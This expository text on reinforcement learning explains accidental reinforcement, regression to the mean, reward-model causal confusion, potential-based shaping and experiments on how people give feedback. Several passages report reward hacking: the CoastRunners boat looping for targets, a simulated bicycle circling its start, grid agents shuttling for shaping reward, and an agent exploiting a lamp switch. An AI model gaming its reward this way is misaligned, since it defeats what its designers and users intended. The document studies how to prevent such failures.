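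Therapists have unintentionally tested, on a large scale, whether rewards strengthen behaviour they follow by chance. To reduce problem behaviour such as self-injury, they often give a client attention or treats on a timetable, whatever the client does. Some of these rewards must arrive just after an outburst, so if chance pairings strongly reinforced behaviour, the treatment would often backfire. It usually works, and Ingvarsson and Fernandez found that accidental strengthening was rare and quick to disappear.

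Pigeons can also tell, up to a point, whether they caused an event. In a 1978 experiment by Killeen, a light went off either because the pigeon had pecked it or by itself. The bird could then earn food by pecking one side key if it had caused the change and the other if it had not. The birds chose correctly in 80 to 90 per cent of trials, and favoured whichever key gave more food. Gomes-Ng and colleagues ran a similar test on six pigeons with three kinds of event. The birds did best when a light went off, worse when the whole cage went dark, and worst when food arrived. In Skinner's experiment the event was food, delivered by a clock, so his pigeons may have found it unusually hard to recognise that they had not caused it.

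### Accidental reward in people

People seem to form fewer rituals than Skinner's pigeons. Ono (1987) gave 20 students three levers to pull, but rewards arrived every 30 or 60 seconds, on a fixed or varying schedule, whatever the students did. Ingvarsson and Fernandez counted only three students who developed a consistent superstition.

A different arrangement produced useless behaviour more reliably. Catania and Cutts (1963), in *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, gave people two buttons. Pressing the first button earned a reward about once every 30 seconds on average, and pressing the second never did. Most people pressed both. Someone who presses the second button and then the first will often get a reward moments after the useless press, and the reward may strengthen both presses. Catania and Cutts then added a delay, so that pressing the first button could not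 earn a reward too soon after a press on the second. The delay reduced or ended the useless pressing, although some people who had it from the start developed more complicated superstitions.

People in this experiment created the pairing themselves by moving from one button to the other, so it was hardly random. A reward that also strengthens earlier acts is useful when those acts were necessary, as when a raccoon has to pick up a coin before it can put it in a box. Here, the reward also strengthened pressing the second button, which contributed nothing.

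The effect of the reward is harder to determine in such experiments because people can also reason about it. In a study by Aeschleman and colleagues, people tried to stop the word "bad" from appearing on a screen, though nothing they did had any effect. Those who saw the word every six minutes reported more control over it than those who saw it every six seconds. When failures are rare, people can easily believe that their method is preventing them. Ingvarsson and Fernandez object that the study measured what people said about their control rather than what they did, and suggest that people may invent a rule from a few coincidences and then follow it.

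### When the trainer learns the wrong lesson

Trainers watch for the effects of what they do, so a coincidence can mislead them too. OnlineStatBook's *Regression Toward the Mean* describes how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was trying to teach flight instructors that praise works better than punishment when one of them objected. The instructor said that cadets he praised for flying a manoeuvre well usually did worse the next time, while those he screamed at for flying badly usually improved. Amos Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article in *Science*, which Decision Science News quotes, tells a similar story about landings.

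The instructors correctly observed that landings got worse after praise and better after shouting, but their comments need not have caused either change. Suppose a cadet's skill never changes and the roll of a fair die sets each landing's score from 1 to 6. The instructor praises a 5 or a 6 and shouts after a 1 or a 2. Praised landings average 5.5 and those that earn a shout average 1.5, but the next landing averages 3.5 in both cases, so scores fall by an average of two points after praise and rise by two after shouting. The landing after a praised one is worse three times in four and better only one time in twelve.

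This is *regression to the mean*. An unusually good result owes something to luck, and the luck probably won't be as good next time. Landings also depend on skill, which varies between cadets, so the effect is usually weaker than with a die. If $\mu$ is the average score of all the cadets, $x$ is a cadet's last score and $r$ is the correlation between one landing and the next, the best straight-line forecast of the next score is

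$$\mu + r(x - \mu)$$

For the die, $r = 0$, so the forecast is the average. If $r$ is 0.5, we should expect a cadet who scored two points above the average to score one point above it next time.

Regression can even hide harm. Suppose praise adds half a point to the next landing and shouting takes half a point away. With the die, average scores now go from 5.5 to 4 after praise and from 1.5 to 3 after shouting. The instructor still sees cadets get worse after praise and better after shouting, even though shouting makes them fly worse. To discover that praise helps, the instructor would have to say nothing after some of the good landings. Average scores would fall by 2 points after silence and by only 1.5 after praise.

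Kahneman answered the instructors with a demonstration. Each instructor threw two coins at a target behind him, without learning where they landed. Those who did best with the first coin mostly did worse with the second, and those who did worst mostly improved, though nobody had been praised or shouted at.

*Specious Learning About Reward and Punishment* (Schaffner, 1985) tested whether people draw the instructors' conclusion even when their comments have no effect. Participants could praise or reprimand an imaginary schoolboy after each day's arrival to try to get him to school on time, but a computer had fixed the arrival times in advance. Most participants still concluded that reprimands worked better than praise. *Punishment Without Cause* (Notz, Boschman and Bruning, 2001) tested for the same error in a field experiment where subordinates' performance was entirely random, and found only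 partial support. The direction of the error also depends on what trainers expect to see. For example, people training a simulated dog have believed that it was responding to them when its behaviour was preprogrammed.

A trainer can make the instructor's mistake only if they see what the learner does next. A rater who compares stored clips, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors did, moves on to another pair after each answer, so they don't see a next attempt that they could misread. Useless behaviour can still get credit later, when the software fits the reward model.

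### Features that accompany success

If a lamp comes on whenever the robot reaches its marked square, every clip that shows an arrival also shows a lit lamp. If raters choose a clip with an arrival over one without it 95 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ between the two clips' total rewards. The fit is equally good however that gap is divided between the arrival and the lamp.

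A simple reward model might give one weight to the arrival and another to the lamp, with both starting at zero. Each correction during fitting changes the two weights equally, so they end up at 1.47 each. This model predicts the raters' choices exactly as well as one that credits only the arrival. It will also pass a test on new clips, as long as the lamp and the arrival still occur together. But if someone switches the lamp on by hand, the model predicts that 81 per cent of raters will prefer a clip with a lit lamp and no arrival to a clip with neither, although the raters would be indifferent. An agent that found the switch could collect 1.47 points at every step without reaching the square.

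Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons stopped performing the act that food had most often followed, because their own feeding behaviour replaced it. A fitted model has no such behaviour to override the link between an act and the reward that follows it, so Skinner's idea that reward strengthens whatever act happens to precede it describes the model better than it describes the pigeons.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in simulated robot tasks. Their reward models made very few errors on comparisons held back for testing, yet agents trained on the learned rewards performed poorly. Irrelevant features that correlated with success, mistakes in the preferences, and gaps in what the model could observe all made the problem worse. Training drove the agents into situations that were unlike the original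 clips and had a high learned reward but a low true reward.

Later work has tried to break such pairings. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) did this for chatbot answers, where a reward model may give credit for length or formatting. They added two kinds of answer pairs to the training data: pairs that differed mainly in irrelevant ways, which they labelled as ties, and pairs that differed in a quality that matters, such as factual accuracy. This raised average accuracy on a standard test of reward models by up to 5.4 per cent.

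Switching on the lamp and reaching square 3 in the corridor both go along with success, but crediting the lamp is a different error from crediting the square. Switching on the lamp brings the robot no closer to its goal, whereas an agent placed on square 3 is one step from the goal. Catania and Cutts's second button is like the lamp, and the raccoon's picking up the coin is like square 3. Clips in which the lamp is lit but the robot fails would show a reward model that the lamp is worthless. More clips that end on square 3 would not remove its credit, because raters who expect the agent to go on to square 4 will keep preferring them, and may well be right about what it will do.

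## When does paying for progress change what the learner should do?

Rewarding a step towards the goal does no harm unless collecting that reward brings the learner a higher return than finishing. To see when that happens, we can assume that the learner always does whatever brings the highest return. Galbicka's rats did not behave like this, but reinforcement learning pushes a program in that direction, so a designer needs to know which policy brings the highest return.

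### A loop that pays

Another corridor also has four squares, this time numbered 0 to 3, so each number is the count of steps made towards the goal. The agent starts on square 0, and the run ends when it enters square 3. The designer gives 1 point for every step forward, nothing for a step back, and 10 more points for reaching square 3. Points are now given for steps, so the first step's points count in full and discounting begins with the second step.

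An agent that steps from 0 to 1 and back gains one point and can repeat the trip. This is a *positive reward cycle*, a sequence of actions that returns to its starting point with a net gain in reward. With discount factor $\gamma$, going straight to the goal earns a total discounted reward of $1 + \gamma + 11\gamma^2$, while shuttling between 0 and 1 forever earns $1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma^2)$.

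| Discount factor | Going straight to the goal | Shuttling between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 12.8 | 50.3 |

A positive reward cycle changes the best policy only if the discount factor is high enough for the repeated gains to outweigh finishing. A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect as a 1 per cent chance, after every step, that someone switches the agent off. The agent then gets 100 steps on average, enough for 50 round trips at a point each, which is more than the prize. At 0.9 it gets ten steps and five round trips, which is less than the prize. With these bonuses, repeating the cycle becomes better than finishing at a discount factor of about 0.96.

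A bigger prize can help, but the size needed depends on the discount factor. At 0.99 the designer would need to offer about 50 points instead of 10, and at 0.999 about 500. A penalty for each step helps only if it is large enough. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example in which every step loses 1 point and every step in the right direction earns 3. A step forward and a step back still bring a net gain of 1. Without discounting, a learner that repeats this enough times earns more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

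If the designer rewards the agent for being on a square rather than for stepping onto it, the shortest way to repeat the reward is to stand still. Marklund and colleagues construct a three-state task in which even slight credit of this kind leads to the worst possible result.

### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that they first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each lap it was rewarded for coming 40 to 100 metres closer to the goal, then lost the same distance without penalty. This is what the agent in the corridor does, except that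 the bicycle had to circle because it could not reverse. Marklund and colleagues describe the agent as circling the goal, which differs from the original passage.

In the boat race, the faulty reward came from the game itself, not from the laboratory. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a computer game in which most people would try to finish the course quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

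If the targets had stayed down, each could have given points only once, and repeating the loop would have earned nothing. One-off bonuses are safer for this reason, but they can still change the agent's best route, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out. Suppose the corridor's only rewards are 10 points at the goal and a one-time bonus of 3 for looking into a side room next to the start, which adds two steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight is worth 8.1. Visiting the room first is worth 3 + 0.81 × 8.1, or about 9.6, so the best policy reaches the goal two steps later.

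### Taking the credit back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus, and proved that one form is safe. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which might say how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

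$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives each state a score. At each step, the agent gains the score of the state it enters, discounted by one step, and loses the score of the state it leaves. This leaves the best policy unchanged whatever scores the designer picks. Engineers borrowed the word "shaping" from behaviour analysis, where the trainer changes the criterion for reward during training, but in the basic version of potential-based shaping the scores stay the same throughout.

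The proof rests on terms that cancel. Over a run of three steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ on entering $s_1$ and loses the same amount on leaving it, and the same happens at $s_2$. However long the run, only the scores of its first and last states remain. The first state is the same whatever the agent does next. The last state contributes nothing if the designer gives every state where a run can end a score of zero, and in a run that never ends, discounting shrinks this contribution to zero. The extra reward therefore lowers every policy's return by $\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Since this holds along every path, it also holds on average when chance affects where the agent goes.

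Suppose each square's potential in the corridor is its number, except that square 3, where the run ends, has a potential of zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonuses change as follows.

| Step | Bonus for progress only | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | +1 | +0.99 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 1 to 2 | +1 | +0.98 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −1.01 |
| 2 to 3 (before the 10-point prize) | +1 | −2.00 |

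Moving from 0 to 1 and back now earns the agent 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0, no matter how often it does so. Going straight earns 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.9801 × 8, or 9.80, exactly as much as the prize alone. The agent gets some points early, and the last step subtracts the same discounted amount from the prize.

Some cycles bring in a little extra reward. Designers often use minus the distance to the goal as the potential. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stands still on a square with a potential of −1 gains 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 per step, for a discounted total of 1 if it never moves. An agent that walks from there to the goal also collects 1 in extra reward, so standing still gives no advantage. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps in a loop may earn something, but no policy can raise its return above the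 others by looping.

Setting the final state's score to zero matters because the agent never leaves that state, and so never gives the score back. The theorem is supposed to hold for any scores, including badly chosen ones. Suppose square 0 has a side exit that ends the run without a prize, and the designer gives that exit a score of 12. An agent that leaves at once collects 0.99 × 12, or about 11.9, which is more than the 9.8 for reaching the goal. If the exit's score is zero, the agent gains nothing by taking the exit. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits this remedy to a 2017 analysis by Marek Grześ.

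### What the guarantee covers

Because the scores don't have to be accurate, designers can take them from unreliable sources. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text, and keeps improving the scores during training. If the scores are wrong about how close a state is to the goal, learning may slow down, but the best policy stays the best. The scores can change during training as long as the agent loses the same score when it leaves a state as it gained when it entered.

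Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added bonus can make a worse policy the best one unless we know more about the environment. DeepMind (2020) explains the boat race in the same way, treating the points for targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. Bahrpeyma warns that the converse does not rule out all other bonuses. The progress bonus in the corridor is not potential-based either, but it does no harm at a discount factor of 0.9.

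Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives another explanation of why the method is safe. For a learning program that keeps a table of estimated values and updates it after every step, adding the potential-based reward has the same effect as starting with the potentials as the estimates and giving no extra reward. This holds if the program chooses actions by comparing the estimates within a state. The designer's opinion about square 2 then serves as an initial forecast, which experience can correct. In a reinforcement learning textbook that Marklund and colleagues quote, Sutton and Barto similarly advise against using the reward to tell an agent how to reach its goal.

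The best potential is the true value of each state. In the corridor without the progress bonus, this would make every step forward give a total reward of exactly zero, counting the prize, while a step back from 1 to 0 would give about −0.2. An agent could then find the best route by looking one step ahead.

The theorem concerns the best policy, but an agent may still learn that policy slowly or never find it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid through a single gap in a line of wall or lava. The agents saw only the squares near them, and stepping into lava ended the run. The table shows the share of new maps the agents solved after training with the wider of two fields of view. Each entry is an average over ten agents.

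| Reward during training | Wall | Lava |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 100% | 76% |
| Goal, plus a bonus for getting closer and no charge for moving away | 0% | 0% |
| Goal, plus a potential based on straight-line distance | 97% | 61% |
| Goal, plus a potential based on the shortest open path | 98% | 93% |

All 20 agents in the second row failed, and by the end of training they moved in loops in nearly every run. They had received the same information about distance as the agents in the third row, but no penalty for moving away from the goal. Going back and forth between two neighbouring squares took six actions, because the agent had to turn round, but it still earned about as much reward as reaching the goal.

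Setting the potential to zero at the end of a run also had a side effect in the lava task. The potentials were negative, so an agent that stepped into lava halfway along gained about 0.5 at once, while the best possible step towards the goal gained about 0.12. Over a whole run, the extra reward is the same whether the run ends in lava or at the goal. But early in training, 53 per cent of runs with the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 23 per cent with no bonus. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar narrowed the agents' view, three of the ten agents that used the shortest-path potential in the wall task got stuck in loops and never learned. The cause is still unknown, but the theorem rules out any net gain from looping there.

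### What a trainer does instead

A good animal trainer prevents loops without a formula. Once Skinner's dog is approaching the cupboard, facing it no longer earns food, so the dog would gain nothing by turning away and back again. In the corridor, a trainer would reward the step to square 1 until the agent took it readily, and from then on only the step to square 2. Potential-based shaping removes the gain from moving back and forth by subtracting reward when the agent goes back, whereas the trainer removes it by no longer rewarding the step that the agent would repeat.

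The trainer's method is safe only while the criterion does not fall. Under the percentile schedule described earlier, which rewards about three attempts in ten, the criterion falls after a run of poor attempts, and a learner could exploit this to collect more reward. Suppose a pupil worked for 1 minute, then 2, and so on up to 20, and then started again from 1. After the first round, the pupil would be rewarded for 13 of every 20 spells, about twice the intended rate, without ever working longer than 20 minutes. Animals and children rarely plan like this, but a program trained to maximise reward could find such a pattern by trial and error.

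Ordinary praise lacks both safeguards. Someone who says "good" when a robot gets closer, and nothing when it drifts away, is giving the kind of reward that sent the bicycle round in circles. To match the formula, they would have to score every position consistently, criticise each retreat as strongly as they had praised the advance, and hold back some praise at the goal to offset what they gave on the way. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) acknowledges that people may find it difficult or impossible to express their advice as a potential. To match the trainer, someone giving praise would have to notice what the learner has mastered and stop praising it, which a rater who sees isolated clips can't do.

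Comparisons between equally long clips can't determine whether a step back should earn a negative reward, even though a rater who prefers approach to retreat seems to count going backwards as a fault. Adding a constant to every step's reward leaves the difference between two such clips unchanged, so 1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back fit the rater's choices as well as 0.5 and −0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, endlessly stepping forward and back earns a discounted total of 50.3 under the first pair and about 0.25 under the second.

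OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. That might have worked if someone had watched the loop and rated it poorly. But Marklund and colleagues describe a 2015 study of how people teach, in which Ho and colleagues found that feedback on single steps can also create a loop.

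## Why do people give credit for intermediate steps?

Someone who praises a dog for every step towards the house may do so for any of several reasons. The praise could be an incentive to repeat the step, or a message that the dog is going the right way. The person may be reacting to an improvement over yesterday, when the dog ran through the flower beds, or encouraging a dog that seems about to give up. They may also be judging its chances of getting inside, since a dog on the doorstep will probably soon be indoors.

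How a learner should respond to praise depends on why people give it. If praise is an incentive, it makes sense for a dog to collect it as often as possible, but if it is a message, hearing it again adds nothing once the dog has understood it. People also treat later steps differently depending on their reason for giving praise, so we can test the explanations against each other.

| Reason for the credit | A step forward that the dog already takes every time | A step back |
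|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Needs no more credit | Has to cost as much as the step forward earns |
| Message about the right action | Is still right, so credit can continue | Is wrong, but the amount of criticism hardly matters |
| Improvement | Is no better than usual, so earns nothing | Is worse than usual, so earns criticism |
| Encouragement | Earns credit for as long as the dog seems to need it | Earns little criticism |
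| Prospects | Still brings the goal closer, so earns credit | Earns criticism if the person judges the change, but perhaps some credit if they judge only where the dog now stands |

A person can have several of these reasons at once.

### Two ways to learn from praise

The 2015 study that Marklund and colleagues mention began a series of experiments testing whether people use rewards and punishments as incentives or as messages. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues) describes the first two experiments, and *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports the whole series.

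Ho and colleagues compared two kinds of learner. A *reward maximiser* treats feedback as reward and looks for the policy that collects the most of it. A *message reader*, which they call an action-signalling learner, treats feedback as evidence of what the teacher wants. It starts with a list of policies the teacher might have in mind and, after each piece of feedback, gives more weight to those that fit it.

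Feedback $f$ runs from −1, the harshest punishment, to +1, the best reward. In the version that Ho and colleagues programmed, each piece of feedback multiplies the odds that the action was right by $e^{2f}$. Praise worth 0.5 multiplies the odds by 2.72, a treat worth 1 multiplies them by 7.39, and silence leaves them unchanged. Suppose the dog is in a corner where it can only go up or right, and considers both equally likely to be correct. If the owner praises it for going up, the probability that up is right rises from 50 to 73 per cent, and a second word of praise raises it to 88 per cent. Praise for going up never makes coming back down seem right to the dog.

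A teacher who praises every right step and scolds every wrong one can teach the whole route to a learner that treats feedback as a message about which steps are right, but the same feedback can lead a reward maximiser to go round in circles. If people think of their feedback as an incentive for a reward maximiser, they should avoid creating such loops, or at least remove them once the learner starts to use them.

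### One move at a time

The experiments used a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog started in the bottom left corner, and the house was in the top right. A path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles were garden. The correct route was up, up, right and right, so the first three moves were intermediate steps.

In Experiment 1a, 39 people gave feedback on all 24 possible moves on the grid. A different dog made each move, so nobody saw a dog learn. People responded on a slider from a mild electric shock (−1), through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats (+1).

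Ho and colleagues then calculated how much reward a dog could collect by walking in circles. In one six-step loop, the dog goes up twice and right once along the path, down twice through the garden, and left to its starting point. A teacher who marks right and wrong moves would reward four of these moves, including the one that leaves the garden, and punish the other two. On average, people's feedback on the six moves added up to +1.20.

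Perhaps people did not realise that a dog would find such a loop worthwhile. To check, Ho and colleagues asked them whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of reward and punishment to nothing. Of the 39 people, 35 thought it would accept two scoldings to get four words of praise, though they split evenly over whether it would accept one shock for one treat. The experimenters used each person's answers to decide whether the longer loops were worth repeating. A two-step loop on the path counted if both moves earned a reward. By these criteria, 36 of the 39 had given feedback that contained at least one positive reward cycle.

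Of the 39 people, 15 marked whether each action was correct, which suits a learner that reads feedback as a message. Another 16 marked whether the dog was somewhere it was allowed to be, so they rewarded it for stepping onto a path tile even when it was walking away from the house. The other eight followed other patterns. Eleven of the 16 had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so most of them had probably understood it. According to Ho and colleagues' first report, only one of the 39 gave feedback that suited a learner that maximises reward.

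The people who rewarded permitted places may have judged where the dog stood, not which way it was going. Or they may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it to go to the house, as an animal trainer might. Each dog made only one move, so they had no chance to start requiring more for a reward. Experiment 1a therefore shows that people's first reactions contain loops, but not whether people would have removed the loops later.

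The scale also mixed words with treats and shocks, and people might use words as messages and treats as incentives. In Experiment 1b, 40 people could give only physical feedback, ranging from a shock or a tap to a rub or a biscuit. Another 40 could give only verbal feedback, ranging from a harsh scolding to strong praise. The feedback contained a positive reward cycle in 36 cases in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group. People apparently used biscuits much as they used praise.

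### A dog that has learned the route

In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained one dog for eight "days" of at most six steps each. The experimenters promised a bonus based on how well the dog would later do by itself, but they had fixed all its moves in advance. The dog wandered at random for two days, then improved, and made no mistakes on days 6 and 7. People believed it was responding to them. Nobody chose the lowest answer on a five-point scale of responsiveness, and everybody rated their own training above the middle of a seven-point scale.

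Credit for the correct intermediate steps fell by about 0.03 a day, but on day 8 it was still about 0.65, which is more than ordinary praise. The dog walked the six-step loop that day. People's total feedback for the loop averaged +0.67, and 24 of the 37 people gave a positive total.

Two perfect days may be too few for a teacher to stop giving credit, so in Experiment 2b another 41 people saw seven perfect days. This time, credit fell by about 0.05 a day. When the dog walked the loop on day 12, the total averaged +0.19 and did not differ reliably from zero. The correct intermediate steps still earned about 0.43, only a little less than ordinary praise.

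A behaviour analyst would expect credit to fade in this way, though a skilled trainer would have withdrawn it sooner. The remaining credit could still reward the dog for looping. If a step forward on the path earns 0.43, going back and forth yields a net reward unless each step back receives feedback close to a scolding. The dog never went backwards along the path on day 12, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would have scolded it enough.

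People also gave slightly more credit for steps closer to the house. In Experiment 2a, each intermediate step earned about 0.06 more than the one before. The difference was smaller in Experiment 2b and may have been due to chance, but it appeared again in all three studies of Experiment 3. A teacher who only wanted to mark actions as right or wrong would have no reason to praise the third step more than the first, but one who judged how likely the dog was to reach the house would, because a dog near the end of the path has fewer steps left to get wrong.

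### A learner that exploits the credit

Experiment 3 tested this more directly because the learners now responded to the feedback. Each of its three studies had 180 people. Every person taught one program for ten days, and each day ended when the learner reached the house or had taken ten steps.

There were two kinds of message reader and four kinds of reward maximiser. The message readers differed in their assumptions about which policies a teacher was likely to want. Two of the reward maximisers learned by trial and error, and two planned ahead using a map of the grid. One of each pair was also initialised optimistically, so that it predicted a reward for every move it had not tried. The dog moved at random one time in five in the first study and never in the second. In the third, the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without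 stepping on the white carpet.

Ho and colleagues first checked with simulated teachers that all six programs could learn the task in the time available. One simulated teacher punished the learner for entering the garden or walking backwards, gave a large reward at the house, and gave nothing for ordinary steps along the path. All six programs, including the message readers, learned from this teacher. Another praised each correct step and punished the rest, and it succeeded mainly with the message readers.

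The human teachers did not find the rule that worked for all six programs. They taught all six to stay on the path and the message readers to go into the house, but most reward maximisers kept collecting praise on the path. In all three studies, people had less success teaching the programs that planned ahead, which were better at maximising their reward, than those that learned by trial and error.

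People also kept rewarding the steps that the learner was exploiting. They gave reward maximisers at least as much credit for intermediate steps as they gave message readers. In the first study, people gave planners slightly more credit than they gave trial-and-error learners. In the second, they tended to give reward maximisers more for the steps nearest the house. The third study found no difference between the learners.

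People kept giving credit for intermediate steps even though they could see how the learner behaved, a simple remedy existed, and they had been promised a bonus for success, as in the earlier experiments. This is the best evidence against the view that people design their feedback as incentives for a reward maximiser. The teachers gave extra reward to learners that got stuck near the house, perhaps to encourage them to go through the door, but the differences in reward were small and the third study did not find them again.

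### Why people might prefer messages

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argues that messages are easier to teach with than incentives. A teacher who uses incentives has to foresee each detour that might earn rewards and punish it heavily enough to deter the learner. Longer tasks require more of this work because every stage has its own detours. If the learner understands that praise means "this is the right way", the teacher doesn't need to guard against them.

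A message can also keep affecting the learner after the teacher leaves. In one of their examples, a mother encourages her toddler, Maria, who is struggling to open a box, and then leaves the room. Maria keeps trying until the box opens. She would have had no reason to continue if she had been working for the encouragement, but she would have had one if she took it to mean that she was close to succeeding.

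Learners can also infer more from a message than it states. When a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair, he may work out that she also wants him to stay off the kitchen counter and away from the shiny object on it, which is a knife. He can then learn about his whole plan after carrying out only the first step.

Ho and colleagues call this *value feedback*, because it conveys how good an action is given what it leads to. This value is a forecast, as it was in the corridor, so the explanations based on messages and on prospects overlap. When Maria's mother encourages her, for example, she is sending a message that contains a forecast.

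People who receive praise also interpret it as a message. The 2019 article describes experiments by Meyer and others in which learners usually took praise as good news and criticism as bad news, but did the reverse if they believed the teacher already knew how able they were. Praise for an easy task then suggested that the teacher had a low opinion of them. If praise were only an incentive, its meaning would not depend on what learners believed the teacher knew.

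### Better than last time

A teacher who only marked actions as right or wrong would give the same feedback for the same step, whichever learner took it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people teach this way. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The experimenters told them that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them how each kind of dog behaved. Bad dogs walked straight through the green tiles, alright dogs avoided them by a needlessly long route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

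In its first two attempts, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the long route, and its first step was the same in all three groups. The experimenters then compared the feedback for that step on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

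People tended to reward the step if the dog had been behaving badly before it, and to punish the same step if the dog had been behaving alright or well. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but that might have been because the trainers were getting tired. Tiredness can't explain why one group rewarded a step that the other groups punished.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which measures how much better it is than what the learner usually does:

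$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of state $s$ if the learner follows its current policy $\pi$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is its expected return if it takes action $a$ first and then follows $\pi$. We can work this out for the corridor in which only square 4 gives a reward, using the earlier values and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Step | If the agent usually tosses a coin | If the agent always steps right |
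|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 3 | 0.9 × 6.62 − 4.72 = +1.24 | 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 |
| From 3 to 2 | 0.9 × 4.72 − 6.62 = −2.37 | 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71 |

The advantage measures how much better an action is than what the agent usually does. An agent that has been wandering at random therefore earns credit for stepping from square 2 to square 3, but the credit falls to zero once it always takes that step. A good animal trainer would also stop giving credit at that point. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the advantage also matches how trainers respond to an imperfect action, which they reward while the learner usually does worse and criticize once it usually does better.

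Feedback of this kind would not create a loop that earns net positive reward. In the table, stepping forward and then back loses more than it gains. The calculation has the same form as potential-based shaping, with the value of each square as its score. But the feedback people gave in Ho and colleagues' experiments contained such loops, so people can't have been following the advantage exactly. They must have given too much credit for going forward or too little criticism for going back.

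The results for the three dogs don't match the advantage exactly either. The alright dog did what it always did, so its step had an advantage of zero, but people clearly punished it. If feedback followed the advantage, people would have punished the good dog most, because its behaviour had become worse, but the feedback for the good and alright dogs did not differ reliably. And in Experiment 2b, a step that the dog had taken correctly for seven days in a row still received feedback of 0.43. People seem to respond both to improvement and to a fixed idea of what is right.

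### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues also built a learning program, *Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans* or COACH, that assumes people's feedback is an advantage. Its policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, $\theta$. When a person gives feedback $f$ on an action, COACH changes those numbers by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The numerator is the change in the parameters that most quickly makes the action more likely. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. The learning rate $\alpha$ scales the changes. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$, the probability of the action, compensates for people having few chances to comment on rare actions.

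In this basic form, COACH does not predict future feedback, so it would not learn to step back to earn praise for stepping forward again. MacGlashan and colleagues proved that if the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy improves until no small change can make it better. The trainer has to estimate how the learner currently behaves, but can do this by watching it.

They tried the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used its camera images to choose an action every 33 milliseconds. Because people need a moment to react, the program applied each piece of feedback to what the robot had done about a fifth of a second earlier and, to a lesser extent, to the actions before that. One of the researchers taught it five behaviours, such as following a ball or going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes.

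For comparison, the same trainer used TAMER, an earlier method that treats feedback as a sample of the reward for an action and chooses the action with the highest estimated reward. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that the trainer built up from parts. It also lost behaviours it had learned when the trainer gave less praise. In one test, the trainer used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball. When the robot later did this and got only one reward, TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying still, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to do it again.

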